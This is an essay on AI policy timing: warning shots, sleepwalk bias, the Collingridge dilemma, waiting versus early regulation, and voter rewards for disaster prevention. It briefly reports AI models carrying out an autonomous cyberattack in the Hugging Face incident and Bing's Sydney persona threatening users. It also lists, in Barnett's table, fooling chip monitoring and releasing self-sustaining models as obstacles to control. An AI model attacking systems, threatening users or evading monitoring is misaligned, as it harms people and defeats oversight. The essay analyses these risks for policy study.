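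Leicht also doubts that anyone will trace a harm to AI in time. A cyberattack that used AI might look like the work of unusually good human hackers. Questions about the method would come long after the blackouts, by which time the government would have tightened network security and left the AI models alone. The framework takes a more optimistic view of detecting AI in cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face case partly supports it. Within about a week of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported. However, OpenAI had the records and chose to publish the finding, which criminals would not do.

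The first big shock may also come from a fairly minor harm, because developers try hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. It might be a fake video of a senior official that causes a stock market panic. Luck partly determines which events become shocks. Leicht thinks the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was a fairly marginal technical event that the media turned into a major one. If the first shock is a wave of job losses, unions and employers will lead the debate, and the specialists who now advise on frontier AI may not be consulted.

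Leicht's last objection is that once politicians have responded to a first shock by forming views on AI and passing laws to match, a second and more relevant disaster will change fewer minds. The research on accumulated experience that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests the opposite. Leicht offers only an analogy and a plausible account of how politicians form opinions, which is weaker evidence. He could still be right about laws, because governments are usually reluctant to replace a law they have just passed.

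### Who decides that an event was a warning

The essayist Gwern objects, more fundamentally, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. People who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising only to take it seriously once something convinces them.

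Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Because Sydney could not carry out its threats, people found them funny. Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch, and the public got used to it. The Cold War's nuclear near misses were more serious but also ambiguous, since people can read them as evidence that the world was lucky or that the safeguards worked.

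Readings of the Hugging Face incident split in this way. One expert quoted by Common Dreams asked what more evidence of catastrophic risk anyone could need. Three months later, Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed poorly restricted agents and a press too willing to repeat what AI companies say about their own products. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* suggests that such splits will get worse because political groups now get their information from separate feeds and no longer share an understanding of events.

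Gwern's point applies best to near misses, because an event that kills thousands is plainly a disaster, though people can still disagree about its cause. His point also gives advisers a reason to say in advance what they would count as a warning, and to get officials to do the same. The trigger conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would do this.

Even people who agree that something went wrong may not learn much from it. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and change the design. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with AI developers, who retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what produced it. If that is right, a government eager to act after an accident might still not know what to require.

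### Acting now or preparing differently

People who hold this view disagree about what to do instead of waiting. Soares and the framework both call for action now. In 2022 Soares considered it defensible to say that the world had never needed governments' help with AI. By 2025 he and Yudkowsky were asking governments to halt frontier development and to prepare to make some use of any warning shots. Soares also still uses incidents to persuade people. The newsletter Against Moloch reports that he wrote in the New York Times about why the Hugging Face break-in mattered.

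Some campaigns put public education first. A campaigner from one of them imagines an AI system that lets thousands of intensive-care patients die. Hospitals would at first blame power cuts or faulty updates, and most people would lose interest before investigators found the cause. The campaigner thinks such deaths would change nothing unless the public already understood what AI might do.

Governments, by Soares's own argument, failed to respond properly after a disaster, so it is hard to expect them to act now without one. Advocates of acting now can reply that they have no better option, since the first real disaster may leave no later chance to act. That is a reason to try, but it does not make success more likely. Public education has less of this problem because it could help whether or not a disaster comes first.

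Leicht still expects shocks to matter, but he wants advisers to depend less on what kind of shock occurs. He recommends investing in the ability to identify AI's part in a crime or catastrophe while people are still paying attention. He also wants frontier AI specialists to build alliances with unions, AI ethicists and other groups they have neglected, so that the specialists still have a voice if the first shock is about jobs or fake videos. Partners would want something in return, and Leicht admits that relations between some of these groups are already bad. Investigators who can trace an attack quickly would be easier to justify to a finance minister, because they would also be useful against ordinary cybercrime.

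## The views that societies act in time and that waiting can be right

Some advisers plan for a crisis and others expect nothing from one, but both groups think governments left to themselves will act late. Some people doubt this, and think forecasters underestimate how much societies do once they see a danger. Others agree that governments usually wait, but think waiting is often the right choice.

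### Sleepwalk bias

When people predict a disaster, they tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert called this error sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts that natural resources would run out, and the millennium bug. He thinks that in most of these cases a catastrophe was possible and people prevented it through determined action.

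Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will act to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what someone would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. If the hypothetical panel on AI incidents says that a serious accident will happen within five years, it may be predicting an accident, or it may only be warning that one will happen if developers keep reporting nothing. Anyone who mistakes the warning for a prediction will think the panel is more pessimistic than it is.

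The confusion can be useful. People know that somebody will act on most dangers, so a warning about what would happen if nobody acted is not very alarming. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, and may lead people to prevent the disaster, making the prediction wrong. Schubert thinks this may be why people make such predictions.

Schubert argues that sleepwalk bias is one reason to worry somewhat less about a forecast disaster, but that other reasons may outweigh it. People who study threats to human survival may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. Optimism can also be self-defeating if everyone relaxes because they expect others to act. Schubert therefore rejects the cartoonist Scott Adams's stronger claim that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming.

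Readers of his post offered counterexamples, such as the First World War, which diplomats failed to prevent despite having more than a month to do so. Some of the successes Adams cites are also doubtful. The Cold War ended because the Soviet Union fell apart, to almost everyone's surprise, rather than because people had found a way out. One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of old warnings to see how they turned out, but admitted that this would be hard. Whoever did this would also have to separate disasters that people averted from disasters that were never coming. If the millennium bug was mostly harmless, as Quiggin argues, it supports waiting and is little evidence of society's foresight.

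In reply to his readers, Schubert listed five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it. Schubert mentions the 2008 financial crisis and, possibly, human-level AI.
- People can see it, but it is not vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns, especially among voters.
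- Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than it looked.

Advanced AI could plausibly meet all five conditions. The rivalry between the United States and China is a conflict of the kind Schubert describes, and Winter and Bullock's worry about speed matches his first condition. Someone could therefore accept that sleepwalk bias is common and still expect governments to act late on AI. Schubert suspects that most people don't adjust enough from one danger to the next, so they expect too much sleepwalking where a danger is easy to see and manage, and sometimes too little where it isn't.

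### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for waiting often starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know what those effects are or will be, and they have to be able to change the technology. Both are rarely true at once, because by the time people know what needs changing, others have arranged their work and habits around the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that by then the technology has also acquired constituencies with an interest in keeping it, who obstruct control.

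Governments have sometimes regulated too soon and sometimes too late. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, thinks that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research because of restrictions it imposed in 2001, and that governments struggle with the harms of social media because they did nothing for two decades. He also mentions the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from 1984 and, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse.

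The dilemma does not favor either waiting or hurrying. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve it. He advised people to prefer decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, revisits this approach in light of current concerns about accountability. By his standard, a reporting duty that expires after three years is safer than either a permanent ban or letting every hospital come to depend on a model that no outsider has examined.

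### The case for waiting

In *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2014) argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems if they develop. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He warns that if fear of worst cases guides policy, "best-case scenarios will never come about". He also thinks people are good at adapting, and that social norms, education and existing law usually solve problems better than new rules do.

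Thierer's main example is the internet. The American government prohibited commercial use of its network until about 1990. A 1982 Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook told students that sending email for profit was antisocial and illegal. The people who made these rules probably meant well and could not imagine what they were preventing. Online shops and search engines did not exist yet, so nobody counted their absence as a loss.

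Thierer notes that the losses from the restriction became clear only after the government had opened the network to business in the early 1990s. This is a good example of hidden losses, though the restriction was a condition for using a publicly funded research network, not an attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Thierer's standard of proof is a bigger problem. In one place he asks for a compelling case that serious harm will follow, which advisers could try to make in advance. In another he asks for clear evidence of actual, "not merely hypothetical", harm, a test that no rule adopted before harm occurs could meet.

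John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2024 essay, *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*. He argues that commentators have never correctly foreseen what a new technology would do to politics and society. The blog post *Cochrane's Law* quotes the essay's example of a safety regulator in 1910 trying to write the rules for the Boeing 737. Airlines and governments learned how to make flying safe over decades, and Cochrane doubts that air travel would have survived an attempt to write the rules first. He expects AI to be the same, because "there has always been time to learn".

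AI law already offers some support for his distrust of forecasts. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, later vetoed, that covered only models costing more than 100 million dollars to train. Within months, Winter and Bullock note, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than 6 million dollars on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier research, but a threshold that seemed sensible in summer 2024 would have excluded one of the world's best models by January 2025.

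Cochrane's other objection to early rules is that established companies use them to keep competitors out. He argues that when the United States deregulated airlines, telephones and trucking, the predicted harm to consumers did not follow, and it became clear how much the old rules had stifled competition. In 2026 he said on a Cato Institute podcast that AI companies have spent enormous sums on models that are out of date within months, so they have good reason to want protection from newcomers. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer also describes talk of AI companies using the law to build a "regulatory moat around their castle".

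The danger is real, but companies lobby both for and against regulation. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. A firm with a large legal department may welcome a licensing scheme that a start-up could not afford, but fight a rule that would delay its next model.

Early restrictions can also prevent large benefits. Cochrane blames vague fears for Europe's near-ban on genetically modified food and for rules that made nuclear power uneconomic. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare for AI, largely agree about nuclear power. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper reactors could have prevented. An assessment of early rules that leaves out such deaths will greatly understate the harm caution can do.

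In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (July 2026), economists including sixteen Nobel laureates urged preparation for an AI-driven economic transformation. Axios reported that Cochrane replied on X, "You must be kidding." He could not see how policymakers could build guardrails before they had any idea what they were doing. On the podcast, he argued that if AI causes job losses, governments can react as they occur.

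That position is reasonable for jobs, because employment statistics appear every month and a government can raise unemployment benefits after people lose their work. But Cochrane's own essay includes a case where governments didn't have time to learn. He thinks a human-engineered virus almost certainly caused COVID-19 and that gain-of-function research "was the one needing regulating". The origin of the virus is disputed, but if he is right, governments needed to restrict that research before the pandemic.

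The blog post turns Cochrane's argument into a law that governments should not regulate a technology until they have enough experience to understand its full impact. His argument does not require a law this strict. He doubts that historians agree even now on how the industrial revolution affected democracy, so a government that waited for full understanding would never regulate.

### When waiting costs less

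A small calculation helps to show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a government can act now at a cost of *c* and prevent a harm completely. If it waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real, which has a probability of *p*. If the danger is real, the government has a chance *q* of responding in time, at a later cost of *c′*. If it responds too late, society suffers the whole harm, *h*. The expected cost of waiting is then:

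*p* × [*q* × *c′* + (1 − *q*) × *h*]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting early costs 10, acting later costs 15, the harm would cost 1,000, and the danger has a 2 per cent chance of being real. With a 90 per cent chance of responding in time, the expected cost of waiting is 0.02 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 2.3. The other rows use the same method.

| Chance of responding in time | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
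|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 10 | Waiting |
| 70% | 6.2 | 10 | Waiting |
| 50% | 10.2 | 10 | Acting now, barely |
| 30% | 14.1 | 10 | Acting now |

Waiting breaks even if governments have about a 51 per cent chance of responding in time. Two people who agree about how likely and how bad the danger is can therefore still disagree about waiting, because they differ on that chance. Cochrane in effect puts it close to 100 per cent, and Schubert's five conditions are reasons to put it lower. Evidence about elections, blocked reforms and past crises helps us estimate this chance, but not how dangerous AI is.

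Whether waiting is justified also depends on how probable the danger is. If the probability is 1 per cent or less, waiting is never the more expensive choice with these costs, however slow the government. At 5 per cent, waiting is justified only if the government has more than about an 81 per cent chance of responding in time. That chance will also differ between harms, and is probably much higher for gradual job losses than for a pathogen designed with AI's help.

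The calculation assumes that the government is indifferent between a certain cost of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, but few people would be if the loss were a catastrophe. It also assumes that the government decides only once and can't learn more and decide again. The cost of acting early has to include forgone benefits as well as compliance, and Thierer says people fail to see those benefits.

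It also assumes that the early measure works, which Cochrane would attack first. Suppose the chance of a timely response is 30 per cent, and that if the early rule fails, the government has the same chance of catching the danger later. The early rule is then worth its cost only if it has a more than 71 per cent chance of preventing the harm. A rule with a 50 per cent chance of working would cost about 17 in all, against 14.1 for waiting. So even when governments are slow, poor forecasts can justify waiting, provided that the forecasts make early rules ineffective and not just slightly clumsy.

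### How often caution was mistaken

The case for waiting would be stronger if regulators often acted on dangers that turned out not to exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such false alarms in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, volume 2 (2013). They examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of something harmless.

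They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the matter. In some, nobody had regulated anything.

The review is a useful answer to people who list old scares as if each were a proven mistake. But four out of 88 is not the error rate of cautious regulation, because the cases came from critics' lists rather than a sample of all early rules. Unsettled cases also shouldn't count as successes for caution. The number of false alarms matters less than the harm they cause. A regulator could be right about the danger of radiation and still impose rules so strict that people burned coal instead, and a count of false alarms would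 not include that damage.

### Whether governments will still be able to act

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can jump quickly, so officials often have to weigh a risk before there is much scientific evidence about it. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared or make some risks impossible to reduce. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that there may also be little time between the first good evidence and the harm.

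The report points to early-warning systems and to rules that require specific safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears. Some governments and companies are also exploring whether developers should have to provide evidence of safety before release. Thierer would object because this puts the burden of proof on the developer. Early warning is easier to reconcile with waiting, because a government that plans to learn from experience needs a way to find out what has happened.

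Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI later will still be able to. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt to frontier development, but the question also matters to people who want something milder. The paper imagines an international ban on training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would enforce it by gathering AI chips in data centres that they could monitor. Barnett then lists fifteen developments that would make this harder, and sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them:

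| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Ways of fooling chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Chips spreading out of sight; chip-making spreading to more suppliers; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or gains from running models longer; the creation or release of a dangerous model; the release of a model that can sustain itself |

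Some of these would be familiar to Collingridge, since dependence and company influence usually make an established technology hard to control. The last row is more specific to AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but running it takes only a few. Anyone with a copy of a dangerous model's weights would therefore need very little hardware to use it, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. This makes restraint much easier before training than after.

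Better algorithms have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, it would fall to 1/27 of its starting level in three years, and a limit on large data centres would catch fewer and fewer dangerous training runs.

Barnett thinks the chance of responding in time is falling. The argument is strongest for control over training, and Barnett accepts that the monitoring this requires matters less to a government that relies mainly on liability law or company reports. Because nobody knows where the points of no return are, Barnett concludes that governments should act early. That makes sense when acting has few drawbacks. Otherwise, the same uncertainty would justify acting at any date, despite almost any drawbacks, since nobody could ever show that it was too soon.

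Most of Barnett's proposals are fairly cheap, though perhaps less so than the paper suggests. Governments would trace existing chips, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talk to rival governments about what they know. Barnett also wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting computing power from large cloud companies. That would keep the chips easy to find but also give business to some of the industry's biggest firms, as Cochrane would point out.

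### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock share much of Thierer's distrust of early rules. They note, for example, that personal computers made a 1992 American law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost at once. Unlike him, they think governments cannot wait to prepare until the need is obvious, because preparation takes years. They propose building regulatory capacity first, an approach they call radical optionality.

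They also suspect that people who want no regulation tacitly doubt that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and an AI system of comparable military importance would need some oversight too. Cochrane partly fits this description. He told the Cato podcast that he hopes AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, but noted that even the biggest past inventions never produced economic growth of 10 or 15 per cent a year. Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier inventions such as the steam engine has less reason to fear that governments will act too late.

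Winter and Bullock cite a reporting rule proposed under President Biden to show how light the burden on companies could be. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They also favour rules that take effect only if a trigger occurs, and definitions that a regulator can update without new legislation. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

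Suppose such preparation raised the chance of a timely response from 30 to 90 per cent. With the invented figures from earlier, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 14.1 to 2.3, so preparation that cost less than about 7.7 would be better than either acting now or waiting unprepared. But nobody has measured how much new staff and better information would raise that chance, and an increase from 30 to 40 per cent would reduce the expected cost by only about 2.

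Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on keeping their options open. They reason that even a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the money. But the same argument would support unlimited spending on preventing nuclear war or the next pandemic, and a government cannot spend without limit on all of them. The case for a well-staffed office and a few reporting duties doesn't depend on this argument.

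Some people who dislike early regulation could accept the modest version. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, a reply to the economists' statement, offers an alternative that asks leaders to build the ability to respond quickly instead of steering AI in advance. Even Cochrane, in the conclusion reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, wants society to strengthen its institutions so that they can "detect and remedy problems as they occur". He means the press, universities and civil society as well as regulators, but none of them can detect much if developers don't share what they know.

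Thierer's side would probably object that an agency with staff, information and legal powers will find reasons to use them, and that companies will try to influence it from the day it opens. Winter and Bullock think it is reasonable to worry about giving such powers to unaccountable officials. They would have legislators limit what the agency may do and supervise it closely. But the narrower its powers, the more likely the danger is to fall outside them.

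## Whether voters reward prevention

Leaders have a political reason to wait for harm if voters reward them for repairing damage but not for preventing it. The best-known evidence that voters do this comes from natural disasters in the United States. Later surveys suggest that Americans want prevention at least as much as relief, so it is unclear why that preference had so little effect on elections.

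### Relief wins votes

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined records of election results, disaster damage and federal spending for 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It divided the spending into relief, which pays for the consequences of a disaster, such as farmers' lost crops, and preparedness, which pays to limit damage from future disasters through measures such as flood control and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

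Healy and Malhotra then estimated how the money a county received in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party there. They compared each county with itself at other elections, so permanent differences between, say, Florida and Vermont do not affect the estimates. They also adjusted for national swings, the damage the county had suffered and the party's share of the vote in the previous election.

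Increasing relief spending from 1 dollar per person to 10 raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every 27,000 dollars. More preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. The margin of error allows for a small reward for preparedness, but not one even a sixth as large as the reward for a similar increase in relief.

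The study tested several explanations for why preparedness projects won no votes. Projects that began and ended within one president's term won none either, so confusion about which president deserved credit does not seem to be the reason. Large projects did no better than small ones. Voters did not seem to forget quickly, since relief three years before an election counted about as much as relief in the final year. The clearest difference was between payments to individuals, which won votes, and collective relief, such as clearing debris, which did not. So voters may have been rewarding money they received themselves rather than relief in general. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that as well.

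### How one dollar saves fifteen

Voters' indifference would matter less if preparedness were a poor investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that it is a very good one:

1. When a county received 1 per cent more preparedness money over two election cycles, its disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower.
2. Damage across the country averaged 47 billion dollars per cycle, and 0.105 per cent of that is about 49.4 million.
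3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged 670 million dollars, so the extra 1 per cent cost 6.7 million. Dividing 49.4 by 6.7 gives 7.37 dollars of avoided damage per dollar spent, in a single cycle.
4. A levee goes on working in later cycles, but it wears out, and a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar saved now. Assuming 6 per cent wear and 4 per cent interest a year, the savings over all future cycles add up to about 15 dollars.

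The 15-dollar estimate is uncertain, since the margin of error in the first step alone allows anything from about 3 dollars to 27. It is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next dollar would save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent ones. But even 3 dollars would be a good return, so their argument that the government spends too little on preparedness doesn't depend on the exact number.

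For each dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Electoral incentives may not fully explain this shift. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failures to help victims afterwards. These disasters did change policy, but partly by leading the government to improve its relief.

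### What county returns leave open

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, meaning unwilling to spend money on disasters before they occur. Malhotra later used the finding on Good Authority, a political science site, to help explain why the United States was so badly equipped for a pandemic.

County returns cannot show that voters are unwilling to reward prevention, however. The results could be the same whether people oppose preparedness spending, like the idea but have never heard of the spending, or know about it but vote on the economy. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) make this objection in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* and suspect that lack of information explains much of the result. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, while few reporters cover the repair of a levee that has not failed. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not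 test this explanation.

Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party in the previous election received more relief, about 1.8 per cent more for each additional percentage point of the vote. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for the earlier vote, but a party might also campaign harder in the places it sends money to, so the size of the reward for relief is somewhat uncertain. This does not explain why voters did not reward preparedness.

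### What people tell researchers

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide 100 million dollars between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no further information, the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness.

Living through a disaster made almost no difference to how much respondents gave to preparedness. Those who reported the most exposure in the past ten years gave about 0.6 million dollars more than those who reported the least, well within the margin of error. County records of damage and injuries did not predict their answers either. This should discourage people who expect a harmful AI incident to persuade the public to support prevention, since even people whose own street has flooded seem to learn little about the value of flood defences.

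Information had a slightly larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from 100 billion dollars to 7 billion. This raised the average amount respondents gave to preparedness from 44.4 million dollars to just under 50 million, with similar effects among Republicans and Democrats. But even after hearing this, respondents still gave about half the money to relief.

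In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam on a river that floods once every ten years. The dam would reduce the damage from a flood by about $20 million. When it cost $14 million, average support was about 6.3 out of 10. When it cost $2 million, support was only about half a point higher. This suggests that few respondents can have been weighing costs against benefits very closely.

Bechtel and Mannino stress that the median respondent gave preparedness less than half the budget and that more than 30 per cent opposed the dam or were indifferent. Gilens and colleagues see mass support in the same answers. Both readings are defensible, but the second is more useful for deciding whether voters are the obstacle, because on Healy and Malhotra's figures preparedness received only about 6 per cent of federal spending on preparedness and relief combined.

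Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust government also favoured putting prevention first. Neither sample was random, but the researchers weighted both to resemble the population.

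The researchers also tried to find out whether people's support for prevention was sincere. Before the questionnaire mentioned prevention, 30 per cent of respondents brought it up in their own words, compared with 33 per cent who brought up relief. Arguments for relief lowered agreement with putting prevention first from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and arguments for prevention lowered support for relief by about as much.

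In the part most relevant to elections, respondents judged an imaginary governor seeking another term. They learned that the governor had either raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, or avoided tax increases and cuts by not spending more. Extra spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. Prevention spending raised the share who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief. This is strong evidence that voters *can* reward prevention, but respondents had almost nothing else to judge the governor by, and no rival was calling the program a waste of money.

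Voters have also approved real spending on prevention. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention measures that American state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to voters in a similar period. That difference amounts to less than one measure. Some of the votes followed a disaster, and legislators may have avoided putting unpopular proposals on the ballot. Still, a public hostile to prevention would probably have rejected more of them.

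Politicians seem not to know how much voters care about preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports a survey experiment on state legislators and the public, which found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' account of the study, respondents saw what their state spent on each and wanted about six times as much of both, though they probably gave little thought to the taxes this would require. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, reports that legislators typically assume voters care more about relief. Legislators do respond to what they think voters want, but remain more willing to spend on relief.

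If legislators are simply mistaken about voters, telling them about the polls might help. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says that officials are wrong to expect voters to ignore or punish spending on prevention. He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. Those conditions are hard to meet, and an opposition party can withdraw its support at any time.

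### Doubt and suspicion

Voters may also hesitate because they doubt that a policy's later benefits will arrive. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports an experiment in a nationally representative survey of Americans. Respondents supported a policy less when its benefits would arrive later, mainly because they doubted that it would work as promised over a long period and that later politicians would stick to it. There was little sign that they simply preferred to have benefits sooner.

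The second doubt is reasonable. A voter who pays for an AI incident office today can't be sure that a finance minister won't close it in four years. If such doubts reduce support, a law that protects the office's budget might win over people who wouldn't be persuaded by another warning about AI. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) reports three more survey experiments, which found that the rules and institutions behind a public investment affected how much people trusted it.

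*Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?* (2021), an experiment in which people chose between policies, found that they only slightly preferred early benefits and that political trust did not affect this preference. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, trust did not predict support for preparedness, but patience did, with the most patient respondents allocating about $2 million more to it than the least patient. Impatience therefore seems to matter somewhat, but not enough to explain why a government would spend so little.

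*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains underspending on prevention with a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Even fully rational voters can then re-elect leaders who they are certain spend too little on prevention, and punish any leader who spends more.

An example with invented numbers shows how suspicion can discourage prevention. Suppose 80 per cent of ministers are honest and propose an expensive prevention program only when the danger is real, which is one time in ten. The other 20 per cent want contracts for their friends and always propose one. Out of 100 ministers, 8 honest ones and 20 dishonest ones will ask for money. A voter who cannot judge the danger should therefore think there is a 20/28, or about 71 per cent, chance that a minister who asks is dishonest. Voting against that minister makes sense, even though most ministers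 are honest. Honest ministers who want to keep their jobs will then stay quiet when the danger is real, and voters will keep re-electing them.

People do seem capable of suspecting leaders who stand to gain from prevention. In the game described in *Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023), citizens could pay to prevent a disaster, and a leader told them what prevention would cost. Citizens trusted the leader less and paid less when the rules let the leader profit from exaggerating the cost. Students played the game in groups of five for real money, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*

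Gilens and colleagues found that people did not consider the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, and their imaginary governor gained support by spending more. These findings count against Gailmard and Patty's model as a description of all prevention, but less so where the danger is hard to judge. Most people know what a flood is, but they have much less to go on when a minister asks for money to guard against an AI model that might help someone design a pathogen.

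### Wanting prevention and voting for it

A person can want the government to prepare for disasters without ever voting on that basis. Political scientists call an issue's prominence in people's minds its salience, and a popular issue can have very low salience.

Suppose that in an electorate of one million, 700,000 voters favour the invented panel's rule on reporting AI incidents and 300,000 oppose it. One supporter in 200 would change their vote over the rule, compared with one opponent in 20. Adopting it would then win the government 3,500 votes and lose it 15,000. If a campaign persuaded 100,000 opponents to support the rule, the government would still lose 6,000 votes on balance. If instead the original supporters cared more, so that one in 40 would change their vote, the rule would win 17,500 votes and the government would gain 2,500 on balance. These figures leave out any influence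 the opponents have beyond their votes.

Polls showing large majorities for AI regulation, including those before the 2026 midterm elections, are therefore weak evidence of what politicians stand to gain from it.

A disaster can draw voters' attention to a risk for a while. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Californians approved 4.1 billion dollars of borrowing for flood control. Experts had already warned about the state's levees, but Healy and Malhotra note that large-scale action came only after the hurricane. The measure won 64 per cent of the vote, and even Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from most of the work, supported it by two to one. This is compatible with Bechtel and Mannino's finding that exposure to disasters doesn't change preferences, because the hurricane may have given people a reason to act on a preference they already had.

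The effect can fade quickly, even where the damage was worst. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The earlier question allowed two answers, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. Support for prevention seems to last longer. Gilens and colleagues found that support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as COVID-19 receded, but people still clearly preferred prevention to relief.

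Some governments prepare anyway. Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, argues that governments prepare where ruling elites have a motive to lead the effort and the state can carry it out. Voters are one possible source of that motive.

### Elections in which prevention was prominent

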